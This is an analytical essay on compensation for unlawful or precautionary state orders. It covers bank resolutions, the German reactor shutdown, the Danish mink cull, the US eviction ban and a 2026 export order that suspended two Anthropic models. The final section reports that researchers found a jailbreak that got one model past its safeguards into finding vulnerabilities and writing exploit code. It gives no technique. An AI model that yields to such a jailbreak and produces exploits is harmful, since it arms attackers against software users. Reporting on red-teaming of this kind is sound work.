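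If the liquidator would have raised only €75 million, the bondholders would have received nothing in insolvency, so the fund owes them nothing. This holds even if a public guarantee later makes the bank worth €110 million, because the valuer must ignore extraordinary public support. The best-known case is the sale of Spain's Banco Popular for one euro in 2017. The EU's resolution authority decided in 2020 that no investor was owed anything.

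The rule has advantages over the American lawsuits. Investors do not have to prove that officials acted unlawfully, the law fixes the baseline in advance, and each group of investors has its own entitlement. But the rule protects them only against doing worse than in insolvency. If the trial judge was right about what bankruptcy would have left AIG's shareholders, the rule would have given them nothing, even if the terms of the loan were unlawful.

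### Credit Suisse: an unlawful write-off

In Switzerland, which is outside the EU, the largest recent dispute began over whether the regulator had the power to act at all. On 19 March 2023 the government arranged for UBS to take over its failing rival Credit Suisse, with large public guarantees and emergency loans. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off bonds with a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. These were "additional tier 1" bonds, which pay more interest than ordinary debt because a bank can cancel them in a crisis. The bondholders received nothing, while Credit Suisse's shareholders, who would normally be paid after them in an insolvency, received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs.

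Roughly 3,000 bondholders challenged the order. In October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled for them in a test case. The bond terms allowed a write-off only in defined circumstances, and the judges held that these had not arisen, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the public help had given it cash, not new capital. The government had issued an emergency ordinance to support the write-off, but the court held that this was not a sufficient legal basis for taking away the bondholders' rights.

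The bondholders have a remedy that AIG's shareholders lacked, because a court can restore a cancelled bond without first deciding what it was worth. If the dispute turns to compensation, a court would again have to choose a baseline. The bonds might have been worth little or nothing without any rescue, but in the same rescue without the write-off, UBS would have taken on the debt and the bonds might have kept much of their value. The second comparison fits the ruling better, since the judges faulted the write-off, not the takeover.

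The court awarded the bondholders no money in 2025. It postponed deciding whether to restore the bonds until its ruling on the write-off became final. FINMA announced an appeal to the Federal Supreme Court.

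## 2011 to 2026: precautionary shutdowns later found unlawful

German power companies, Danish mink farmers and American landlords were running ordinary, lawful businesses when officials restricted them as a precaution, whereas the banks and car makers in the rescue cases were already failing. The officials in all three countries turned out to have lacked a proper legal basis. Denmark's parliament compensated the farmers. Germany paid its power companies, but for a decision other than the unlawful one. Only the American landlords have persuaded a court that an order can exceed an agency's legal powers and still count as a taking.

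### Seven German reactors

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Four days later Chancellor Angela Merkel and the leaders of the German states that had reactors agreed to take the seven oldest offline for three months while experts reviewed their safety. A few months earlier, her coalition had extended the permitted lifetimes of Germany's reactors by an average of twelve years.

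German states supervise the reactors on their territory, so each state issued its own order, using reasons supplied by the federal environment ministry. The states relied on a section of the Atomic Energy Act that lets a supervisor shut a plant temporarily if it is breaking the law or may endanger life, health or property. Nobody claimed that the seven plants had breached their licences. The ministry argued that Fukushima had made supposedly remote risks look real, and that this justified a pause.

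RWE, which owned two of the reactors, both at Biblis in Hesse, sued within weeks. In February 2013 the Administrative Court of Hesse held that the closure was unlawful because the state ministry had not given RWE a hearing, established the conditions that the Act required, or used its discretion properly. The Federal Administrative Court refused leave to appeal that December. A hearing would have forced the ministry to explain what danger it saw at Biblis that it had not seen a week earlier.

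The operators then sued for damages. RWE claimed €235 million, EnBW €261 million and E.ON about €380 million. A regional court in Hanover dismissed E.ON's claim in July 2016 because E.ON had never challenged the closure orders. Under German law, an injured party cannot recover damages for officials' mistakes if it carelessly or deliberately failed to use a legal remedy that could have averted the loss. A court in Bonn had rejected EnBW's claim on similar grounds three months earlier.

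The rule was harsher in practice than it appears. Because the states had not declared the orders immediately enforceable, a lawsuit would have suspended them automatically, and E.ON could have kept generating. But restarting an old reactor days after Fukushima would have outraged the public and antagonised the company's regulator. RWE did sue but still left Biblis switched off, which made it harder to attribute all the lost output to the order. Its claim for the three months never produced an award.

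### What Germany's €2.4 billion paid for

The settlement that Germany reached with the operators in March 2021 is easily mistaken for compensation for the moratorium. It actually resolved disputes over a law passed in the summer of 2011, which ended the operating rights of eight reactors at once and set closing dates for the other nine. The government agreed to pay about €2.43 billion:

| Company | Payment |
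|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million |
| RWE | €880 million |
| EnBW | €80 million |
| E.ON | €42.5 million |

The payments followed from a Federal Constitutional Court judgment of December 2016. The court upheld the phase-out and held that it was not an expropriation, because the state had not acquired the reactors for its own use. American judges had used much the same distinction against the owners of the Manila oil depots and the gold mines. But the German court also held that a law restricting the use of property can be disproportionate if it provides no compensation, and that this law was disproportionate in two respects.

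An earlier phase-out law had given each reactor a fixed quota of electricity, and Vattenfall and RWE could not use up all of theirs before the new deadlines. Companies had also invested in their plants, relying on the lifetime extension of late 2010. The court protected those investments only if they were made before the moratorium, since companies could not safely count on the extension after that. The moratorium therefore limited what the operators could later recover, even though the administrative courts had found it unlawful.

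Parliament's first attempt to provide compensation, in 2018, also failed in the Constitutional Court. The settlement followed a few months after that ruling. In return for compensation, the companies dropped their remaining cases over the phase-out, including an international arbitration in which Vattenfall had claimed billions.

### Denmark's mink

On 4 November 2020 the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced that farmers must cull every mink in the country, at least 15 million animals. The coronavirus was spreading on mink farms, and health officials feared that one mutated strain might make vaccines less effective. Danish law let the authorities cull infected herds and herds within a set distance of them, but not healthy mink elsewhere.

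The government admitted within days that it had lacked the legal authority for the cull, and the food minister resigned. Parliament supplied that authority in December, when most of the animals were already dead. It also banned mink farming for the following year and later extended the ban to the end of 2022. Money was the farmers' only practical remedy, because a court could not restore a breeding herd that took decades to build up, as it could let a reactor restart by setting aside a closure order.

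An official commission found in June 2022 that Frederiksen's statements to the public on 4 November were grossly misleading, though she had not known that the government lacked authority. It also criticised several senior civil servants. Parliament reprimanded her but did not seek an impeachment trial.

The political parties had agreed on compensation in January 2021, at an estimated cost of up to 18.8 billion kroner (about €2.5 billion). The scheme covered the animals, the farms' buildings and equipment, and lost future earnings. It also covered suppliers that depended heavily on mink farming. Those suppliers, like the heliport operator in Washington, would probably have got nothing from an American court.

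Denmark's constitution requires full compensation for expropriation, so parliament had both a legal and a political reason to be generous. Its decision meant that farmers did not have to prove that the unlawful order amounted to a taking, and the state could not argue, farm by farm, that the virus would soon have reached the herd anyway. These two issues had defeated many American claimants.

### The American eviction ban

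The US eviction moratorium was a similar precaution, but Congress never created a compensation scheme specifically for it. In *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States*, Prost (2024) described how it came about. In March 2020 Congress imposed a 120-day ban on starting eviction proceedings over unpaid rent at properties with certain federal support. After that ban expired, President Trump told health officials to consider a broader one. On 4 September the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) barred landlords nationwide from evicting tenants who declared that they could not pay. Tenants still owed the rent, and landlords could still evict for other reasons, such as crime on the premises.

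The CDC reasoned that evicted people would crowd into shelters or relatives' homes and spread the virus between states. It relied on a 1944 law that lets it make rules it considers necessary to stop disease from crossing state lines. Congress extended the eviction ban by a month in December 2020, and the CDC then extended it several times itself. Congress also provided $25 billion in rental assistance in December 2020 and another $21.55 billion in March 2021.

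A group of landlords led by the Alabama Association of Realtors sued to overturn the ban. They won in a federal trial court in May 2021, but the judge suspended the ruling during the government's appeal, so the ban stayed in force. The *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2025), filed by the Solicitor General, the government's chief Supreme Court lawyer, recounts what followed. The justices at first left the suspension in place. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed that the agency had exceeded its powers, but voted not to intervene because the ban was due to end within weeks. When the ban expired, the agency issued a slightly narrower one.

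In August the U.S. Supreme Court lifted the suspension, which ended the eviction ban. The majority thought the landlords were "virtually certain" to win. The 1944 law lists measures such as fumigation and pest extermination, and the majority said it "strains credulity" to read the law as allowing a national ban on evictions. Three justices dissented.

By then other landlords had filed *Darby* in the Court of Federal Claims, seeking compensation. The government replied that the Supreme Court had in effect confirmed that the ban was unauthorised, and that an unauthorised act cannot be a taking. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the takings claim in 2022, along with the landlords' claim of illegal exaction. The landlords apparently had no way to be compensated for an unauthorised act, a gap that Judge Laramore's view of the gold-mine order had opened decades before.

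### *Cedar Point* and the right to exclude

The landlords argued only that the ban was a physical taking and expressly gave up any claim that it was a regulatory one. That was a sensible risk. Multifamily Dive reported that Ethan Blevins of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for property owners, reviewed more than 200 state-court rulings on regulatory takings and found that owners almost always lose.

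Their main authority was *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*, the Supreme Court's June 2021 decision on a California rule requiring farms to admit union organisers. The organisers did not live on the land or take it over, so a court might have assessed the rule under the *Penn Central* test, which weighs several factors. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, held that the rule was a physical taking however short the visits were, because it took the owners' right to keep people out and gave it to others. The government must pay for such a taking, and courts do not weigh the *Penn Central* factors first.

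Under the exceptions Roberts left, an isolated trespass is not a taking, and neither is an entry that property law has always allowed, such as one made out of necessity. The government may also still make health and safety inspections a condition of a licence. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought that a rule giving outsiders temporary access regulates the owner's right to exclude rather than appropriating it.

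The government relied on *Yee v. City of Escondido* (1992), in which owners of a mobile-home park challenged rent control. The Supreme Court found no physical taking because the owners had invited the tenants in, as the landlords in *Darby* had. Prost did not think this was decisive. The owners in *Yee* could still evict tenants who failed to pay. Almost every tenancy also begins with an invitation, so the government's argument would make nearly all rules about tenants immune from physical takings claims. She could not see why having to let organisers visit a farm should infringe the right to exclude if having to house a non-paying tenant for months did not.

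The comparison is strong once a landlord has a legal right to remove the tenant, but it describes courts' general treatment of housing law less well, because many ordinary rules delay evictions. Prost answered that this ban was unprecedented and stopped evictions for non-payment outright, but she did not say how long a more ordinary delay could last before it became a taking.

### Unlawful but "authorised"

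The other half of the case concerned the word "authorised". Everyone agreed that only an authorised act can be a taking. Prost, writing for two of the three judges, held that in this context the word does not mean lawful. The question is whether the act is "chargeable to the government". Her test has two steps:

1. Was the official acting within the normal scope of the job, for example by trying in good faith to carry out an act of Congress?
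2. If so, did the official ignore an explicit prohibition, or some other clear sign that Congress did not want this done?

If the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no, the act will usually count as authorised for a takings claim, even if the statute turns out not to have allowed it.

Her main precedent was *Del-Rio Drilling Programs v. United States* (1998), in which officials had refused a drilling permit. The Federal Circuit held that any mistake the officials made in reading the law would not defeat the company's takings claim, because interpreting that law was part of their job. She cited *Hooe v. United States* (1910) for the opposite result. In that case, a federal agency rented all of a building except the basement but used the basement anyway. Congress had specified that the rent it approved was full payment, so the owners could not claim more.

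The eviction ban passed both steps easily. Stopping disease from spreading between states is one of the CDC's core functions, and three Supreme Court justices had thought the CDC's reading of the law at least arguable. Congress had not prohibited the ban and had extended it. Prost added that under the government's view, officials could occupy a building for months, fight the owner's efforts to remove them, and then refuse to pay because they had no authority to occupy it.

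Oddly, the test means the government may owe money if officials honestly misread their powers but nothing if they knowingly defy Congress, even though the owner may suffer the same loss either way. Prost explained that the authority requirement protects Congress's control over spending, which rogue officials should not be able to override. She also expected a court to stop a flagrant abuse fairly quickly.

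The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Appellate Court Rules in Favor of Takings Lawsuit* gives a simpler reason for the same outcome: the Takings Clause requires payment whenever the government takes property for public use, whether or not the taking is lawful. The post also notes evidence that both administrations kept the ban going largely for political reasons. If a claimant had to prove good faith at trial, such evidence could complicate the case, since the government would have an incentive to argue that its own officials had acted in bad faith, though it did not argue this in *Darby*.

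### Judge Dyk's dissent

Judge Timothy Dyk, who had written the car dealers' ruling, thought the majority had abandoned more than a century of precedent. In his view, an official who breaks some other law or gets the facts wrong may still be acting with authority, but one who goes beyond the statute that grants the power is not. He cited a 1920 case in which an army general took land for a military post under a law that gave this power only to the Secretary of War. The Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing for the period before the Secretary approved the taking.

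Dyk also argued that the ban would fail the majority's own test. The CDC had used the 1944 law mainly for quarantine and isolation, and in 76 years had never used it to stop evictions. The Supreme Court thought the CDC's claim to this power was barely credible, which makes it hard to call the power normal. Prost replied that the pandemic was not normal either and that the CDC's duty was to control disease, whatever measure it used. Her answer works for an agency with a broad mission, but if duties are defined that generally, they cover almost anything such an agency does in an emergency.

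The two judges' arguments from the older cases are more evenly matched. The wording of those cases more plainly supports Dyk, especially *Hooe*, which refers to acts "without the authority of Congress". But Prost pointed out that in most of the cases Dyk cited, officials had ignored a specific limit set by Congress.

Their sharpest practical disagreement was over what the landlords should have done. Dyk wrote that the proper remedy for an unauthorised order is an injunction, and that these landlords had never asked for one. They waited almost eleven months and then sued for money. E.ON lost in Germany for the same reason, but the rule is easier to defend there because a lawsuit normally suspends the order at once. The Alabama landlords did seek to have the ban set aside and won, but it stayed in force for more than three months while the government appealed. Even if the *Darby* landlords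 had joined them, they would have recovered none of the rent already lost.

Dyk warned that the ruling exposed the government to claims that could exceed $50 billion and would discourage legitimate programmes. The Volokh Conspiracy post called that prospect "a feature, not a bug".

### The government gives up its appeal

The government asked all the active judges of the Federal Circuit to rehear the case. They refused on 6 June 2025, with three of the ten participating judges dissenting. Judge Raymond Chen agreed with the refusal because he thought Prost had applied the court's precedents correctly. But he also found Dyk's reading of the Supreme Court's cases reasonable, and he called *Darby* an "ideal vehicle" for the justices to settle the question.

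Dyk, now joined by Judge Tiffany Cunningham, raised a new objection. The eviction ban was plainly a discretionary policy choice, so the landlords could not have sued over it in tort. By borrowing the idea of an official's "scope of duties" from tort law, he wrote, the majority had let landlords recover through a takings claim what Congress had refused them in tort. This overstates the overlap between the two kinds of claim, because a takings claimant must still show that the government took property, and carelessness alone never proves that.

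The Solicitor General twice asked the Supreme Court for more time to appeal, and in September 2025 had not yet decided whether to do so. The Supreme Court's docket, *United States, Applicant v. Darby Development Company, Inc., et al* (2025), shows that the Chief Justice granted both requests. *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry’s Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025) reports that the final deadline, 3 November, passed without a petition. Poist wrote it for the National Apartment Association, which had once been a party to the suit.

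The Federal Circuit's ruling binds the Court of Federal Claims, but it is narrower than some press reports suggest. The judges were deciding whether to dismiss the case at the outset, so they assumed that the landlords' allegations were true. No court has yet found that a particular landlord suffered a taking or decided what the taking was worth. The government's two main arguments did not include the necessity defence, so the court did not consider whether a pandemic could excuse payment.

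### Settling with more than 2,600 landlords

After the case returned to the trial court, the two sides began to negotiate. According to the Associated Press report *Landlords want $1.5 billion bailout from federal government over lost pandemic payments* (Casey, 2026), more than 1,500 owners were hoping for as much as $1.5 billion in May 2026. Their individual losses ranged from a few thousand dollars to more than $14.5 million. The Justice Department would not comment.

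A revised complaint at the end of August raised the number of claims to 2,633, just before the six-year time limit ran out. The trade publication Multifamily Dive reported that earlier complaints had sought $26 billion, but that the landlords' lawyer, John McDermott, expected the government to pay about $1 billion, or roughly $380,000 per claim on average. The $1 billion is his working assumption, not an agreed sum, and he had said in the spring that landlords still needed to submit rent records to support it.

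The loss caused by the ban is hard to measure, partly because unpaid rent can include rent the landlord would have lost anyway. Suppose a tenant who owes $1,500 a month stops paying in October 2020 and stays until the end of August 2021. Without the ban, the landlord could have evicted the tenant and had a new one paying by January.

- Unpaid rent over eleven months: $16,500
- Rent lost because of the ban, January to August: $12,000

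If the landlord received $9,000 in rental assistance, the government would want to subtract all of it and pay $3,000. The landlord could reply that the first $4,500 covered October to December, when the ban made no difference, and ask for $7,500. The two sides also disagree about the end date. McDermott said courts were so backed up after the ban that some landlords waited six months for a hearing.

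The federal ban may have cost some owners little. Casey notes that 43 states had imposed moratoriums of their own, and the CDC's order did not apply where a state gave tenants at least as much protection. Eric Dunn of the National Housing Law Project, a tenants' rights group, argued that landlords had already benefited from $46.5 billion in rental aid. Landlords answer that the programmes were slow and badly run, and that Arkansas and Nebraska did not accept all of the money. Prost wrote in a footnote that if the aid had reached the landlords who were owed rent, there might have been little left to sue over.

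### What remains of the either-or rule

*Darby* weakens the rule, which the AIG trial judge followed, that an unlawful demand could be an illegal exaction but not a taking. Prost assumed that the CDC had exceeded its statutory powers but still let the takings claim go ahead. An order can therefore be unauthorized for an exaction claim and still count as authorized for a takings claim.

After the ruling, a judge can no longer reject a takings claim simply by finding that officials exceeded their statutory authority. The ruling does not formally abolish the rule, since Prost's opinion never mentions *Starr*. She also did not decide whether the landlords had an exaction claim, because they told the court that they needed only one claim to survive.

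It is less clear that *Darby* would have helped AIG's shareholders on this point. Emergency lending was part of the Federal Reserve's job, but the government could have argued that the 1945 law on acquiring control of corporations, which the trial judge had cited, was an explicit prohibition. The lawyers' emails about "thin ice" might also have counted against good faith. The government would then have been arguing that the rescue terms were too clearly unlawful to be a taking, an uncomfortable position that Prost's test allows.

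### Gyms, restaurants and the eviction bans of the states

During the same pandemic, state governments closed gyms, restaurants, bars and many other businesses. The owners' takings claims mostly failed, even though the owners often lost all their income for weeks or months, while most landlords kept collecting rent from most tenants.

Closing a gym is not a physical taking under *Cedar Point*, because the state has not let anyone onto the property. Courts therefore apply the *Penn Central* factors, which tend to favour the state when a closure is temporary and protects public health. In April 2020 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court relied on the Lake Tahoe case to reject a challenge by several businesses and a candidate's campaign committee. In 2022 the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas rejected a takings claim by a tanning salon, which a city had closed for about seven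 weeks.

Michigan bowling alleys and skating rinks sued state officials in federal court, but the appeals court held in 2022 that the state's immunity protected the officials.

Michigan's gyms offer a closer comparison with *Darby*. Their case shows that an owner with only a regulatory takings claim gains little from a finding that the order was unlawful. The governor kept the gyms shut from March to September 2020. That October the state's Supreme Court held that she had lacked authority to issue emergency orders after the end of April. The state's Court of Appeals still rejected the gyms' takings claim in 2022. It applied the *Penn Central* factors and gave great weight to the orders' public health purpose.

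The size of their losses does not easily justify treating landlords differently from gym owners. Prost acknowledged that other measures might have cost landlords just as much without being a taking, and quoted the Supreme Court's statement in its raisin decision that the Constitution is "concerned with means as well as ends". Justice Harlan had objected to this kind of distinction when the government closed the gold mines, and the pandemic cases strengthen his objection. A state that closes a gym for six months to keep people apart will probably owe the owner nothing, but a federal agency that keeps tenants in their homes for the same purpose may have to compensate their landlords.

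Even landlords have often lost against states and cities. State courts have mostly held that eviction bans are not takings, as The Volokh Conspiracy concedes. A federal judge in Seattle dismissed a proposed class action over bans in Washington State, ruling that landlord-tenant rules are generally not physical takings, according to Law360's *Wash. Landlords' COVID-19 Eviction Moratorium Suit Tossed*. The federal appeals court for Minnesota sided with landlords in 2022. In June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to resolve the conflict among courts in a case about Los Angeles's ban. Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch dissented.

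## June 2026: the order that took two AI models offline

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the AI developer Anthropic switched off its two newest models for all customers worldwide because the US Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. No earlier US export control had removed a commercial AI product from sale, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). As with the German reactors and the Danish mink farms, officials restricted a lawful business as a precaution. The order lasted only 18 days and ended through negotiation.

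### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public, having trained it to refuse dangerous requests and added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts.

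Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. From then on Anthropic needed a licence to export either model or to let any foreign national use it, even inside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) puts the deadline for complying at 90 minutes, while Anthropic said the order took effect immediately. Disobeying it would have exposed the company to civil and criminal penalties, according to the trade publication Cyber Security News.

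The letter did not bar Americans from using the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones online. In a compensation case, the government could argue that it never stopped Anthropic from serving Americans. That argument looks weak for the first few days, because Anthropic had so little notice, but somewhat stronger for each later day by which the company might have built a nationality check.

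The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix a flaw in Fable 5 or withdraw it, and Anthropic had refused. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had offered only verbal evidence and that the letter did not detail their concern. Both accounts could be true, since officials can give a warning without showing their evidence.

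### Two accounts of the danger

Officials acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards through prompting. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

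Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It later reported that, in its tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. It also reported that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic added that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had tested the original safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

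Anthropic had a stake in these results, but it named the models, which makes the comparison easier to check. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

The government's better argument is that the jailbreak might have led to something worse. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities, and Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually defeat those safeguards broadly. Three days after launch, an official could not easily know whether a worse jailbreak would soon follow. That risk also partly explains why the government left other companies' models alone, since by Anthropic's own account none of them matched Mythos 5.

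Some observers suspected a different motive. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, which suggests hostility in his department but does not show why another department issued it.

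### Partial release and withdrawal

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, in which he dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5, the public version, stayed offline.

Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier would also make Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding work. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access the next day.

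Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to powerful new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing and research. It presented these commitments as partly a continuation of existing work and partly its own proposals. That would make it hard to portray them as concessions the government had extracted, although Anthropic was negotiating while its newest product was off the market.

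### Export control law as a power to halt AI

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security normally does this through published rules. It can also send a company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation.

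The bureau has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. This one was unusual because it covered every foreign national in the world.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries.

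The most serious legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the developer's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of software as outside its control if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The House would have had little reason to pass it if the power already existed.

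Letting a foreigner in the United States see controlled technology can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But the rule covers the release of technology or source code, and a Fable 5 user sees neither. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* anticipates the government's best reply, distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay answers that the same rules exempt object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

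Alternatively, Rozenshtein suggested, an answer that helped somebody build a cyberweapon might itself be a controlled export, because the regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. This theory fits the government's stated worry better than the idea that all access is an export. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers, and did not specify which controlled items the models were necessary for.

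The order was also much broader than the danger it described. The military intelligence rule applies to a defined group of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order shut out Canadians and Britons too. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models.

On 18 June four members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the Act's interagency and public notice process for identifying emerging technologies. They also asked what evidence he had and whether comparable models had the same abilities (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

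### How far the Act shuts out the courts

A business that thinks an agency has exceeded its powers would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), but Congress largely closed that route for export controls. Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions exercised under the 2018 Act, with two exceptions, from the APA's rules on agency procedure and judicial review. A challenger can still argue that the agency acted ultra vires (beyond its powers), but judges seldom accept this argument.

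Writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, Judge Katsas (2022) explained the test for claims that officials exceeded their statutory powers in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, a case about a Chinese spinning mill that the Commerce Department had blacklisted over forced labour. Officials must have plainly exceeded their powers and broken a "specific prohibition in the statute that is clear and mandatory"; merely misreading the statute is not enough. Katsas quoted an earlier description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

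The mill lost, partly because the Act also lets the Commerce Department take any other action needed to carry it out, unless the law prohibits that action. The same court had rejected a challenge by the courier company FedEx days earlier. In both cases the judges deferred to the government on national security and foreign affairs.

Under that test, most of the objections to the June order would carry little weight. Katsas dismissed the mill's argument that a pending bill showed the department lacked the power it was using, so the Remote Access Security Act would probably not help an AI company either. He also doubted that an agency acts ultra vires when it breaks its own regulations, and the list of countries and much of the detail about what counts as a release come from regulations. The lack of an interagency review might be a better ground, because the statute requires one, but a challenger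 would have to show that the requirement clearly applied to interim controls.

An ordinary lawsuit against the order might well have succeeded, but an ultra vires claim probably would not have. This weakens a common argument against compensation, which is that the usual remedy for an arbitrary order is an injunction. Justice Burton told the gold-mine owners this, and Judge Dyk said much the same to the landlords in *Darby*, but a developer halted under export control law has little prospect of getting an injunction. The Act's exemption does not mention the Tucker Act, however, so a claim for money in the Court of Federal Claims remains possible, whatever its merits.

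### The customer that sued

The first to challenge the order in court was a customer, Legion LegalTech, which makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. The company is American, based in San Jose, California, but its developers include Canadians working in Canada. It sued the government in a federal court in Washington on 23 June.

Legion said it had suddenly lost the main tool its developers used, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*. It argued that AI develops so fast that a company cannot catch up after a suspension, and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5.

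Legion asked the court to set the order aside and to block its enforcement in the meantime. Press accounts of the suit mention no request for damages. Legion's theory of harm suited a request for a preliminary injunction, which a court will normally grant only if the claimant is likely to suffer harm that money cannot repair later. The same theory would have been awkward in a claim for compensation, because Legion would have had to put a price on its loss. Such a claim would also have faced the problem that defeated the heliport operator in Washington, since the government had restricted Legion's supplier and not Legion itself.

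On the merits, Legion argued that the order went beyond what the export control statute allows. It also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act and on a sanctions law that bars controls on "informational materials". The court where it filed is bound by Katsas's decision, so Legion's chances were probably poor.

Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) noted on 31 July. The court therefore never ruled on whether the order was legal. An order that lasts 18 days will often end before a court can rule on it, and by then only money could make up for the loss.

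### What the shutdown cost

Neither of Anthropic's statements on the order gives a figure for lost sales or mentions compensation. The loss would be hard for outsiders to estimate because the company's other models stayed available and many customers could switch to them.

Suppose Fable 5 would have earned $10 million a day, and customers instead spent $7 million of that on Anthropic's older models. Over 18 full days offline, the company would have missed $180 million in Fable 5 sales but lost only $54 million overall. The loss would be smaller still if some customers postponed work until July. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the order, so there was little sales data to estimate from. Sales after 1 July would be better evidence, but they might include the postponed work, and by then the new classifier had made the product slightly less useful for programmers.

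Anthropic had other costs, such as staff time on the new classifier. A court might not count these as losses from the order, because a careful developer would probably have dealt with the jailbreak anyway. Customers like Legion lost working time that would not appear in Anthropic's accounts.

### Why a developer might choose not to sue

Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but complied with it and negotiated. When Legion sued, Anthropic said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter quickly.

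Anthropic had practical reasons not to sue. The controls would last until the bureau changed or withdrew them, so Anthropic would have been suing the officials who could put its models back on sale. According to InfoQ (2026), Sacks had said the administration hoped Fable 5 would return to general release once Anthropic fixed the problem. A lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the fix, and it would probably have failed under the Act. Anthropic would also need the government's cooperation on later models, and it had confidentially filed to list its shares earlier that month. AIG's directors weighed similar considerations in 2013 before declining to sue.

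Anthropic was already suing the government, so fear of antagonising it cannot be the whole explanation. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its models on government contracts. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed another petition against that label on 18 June, six days after the export order. A more likely explanation is that the export dispute, unlike the one over the label, could be resolved quickly.

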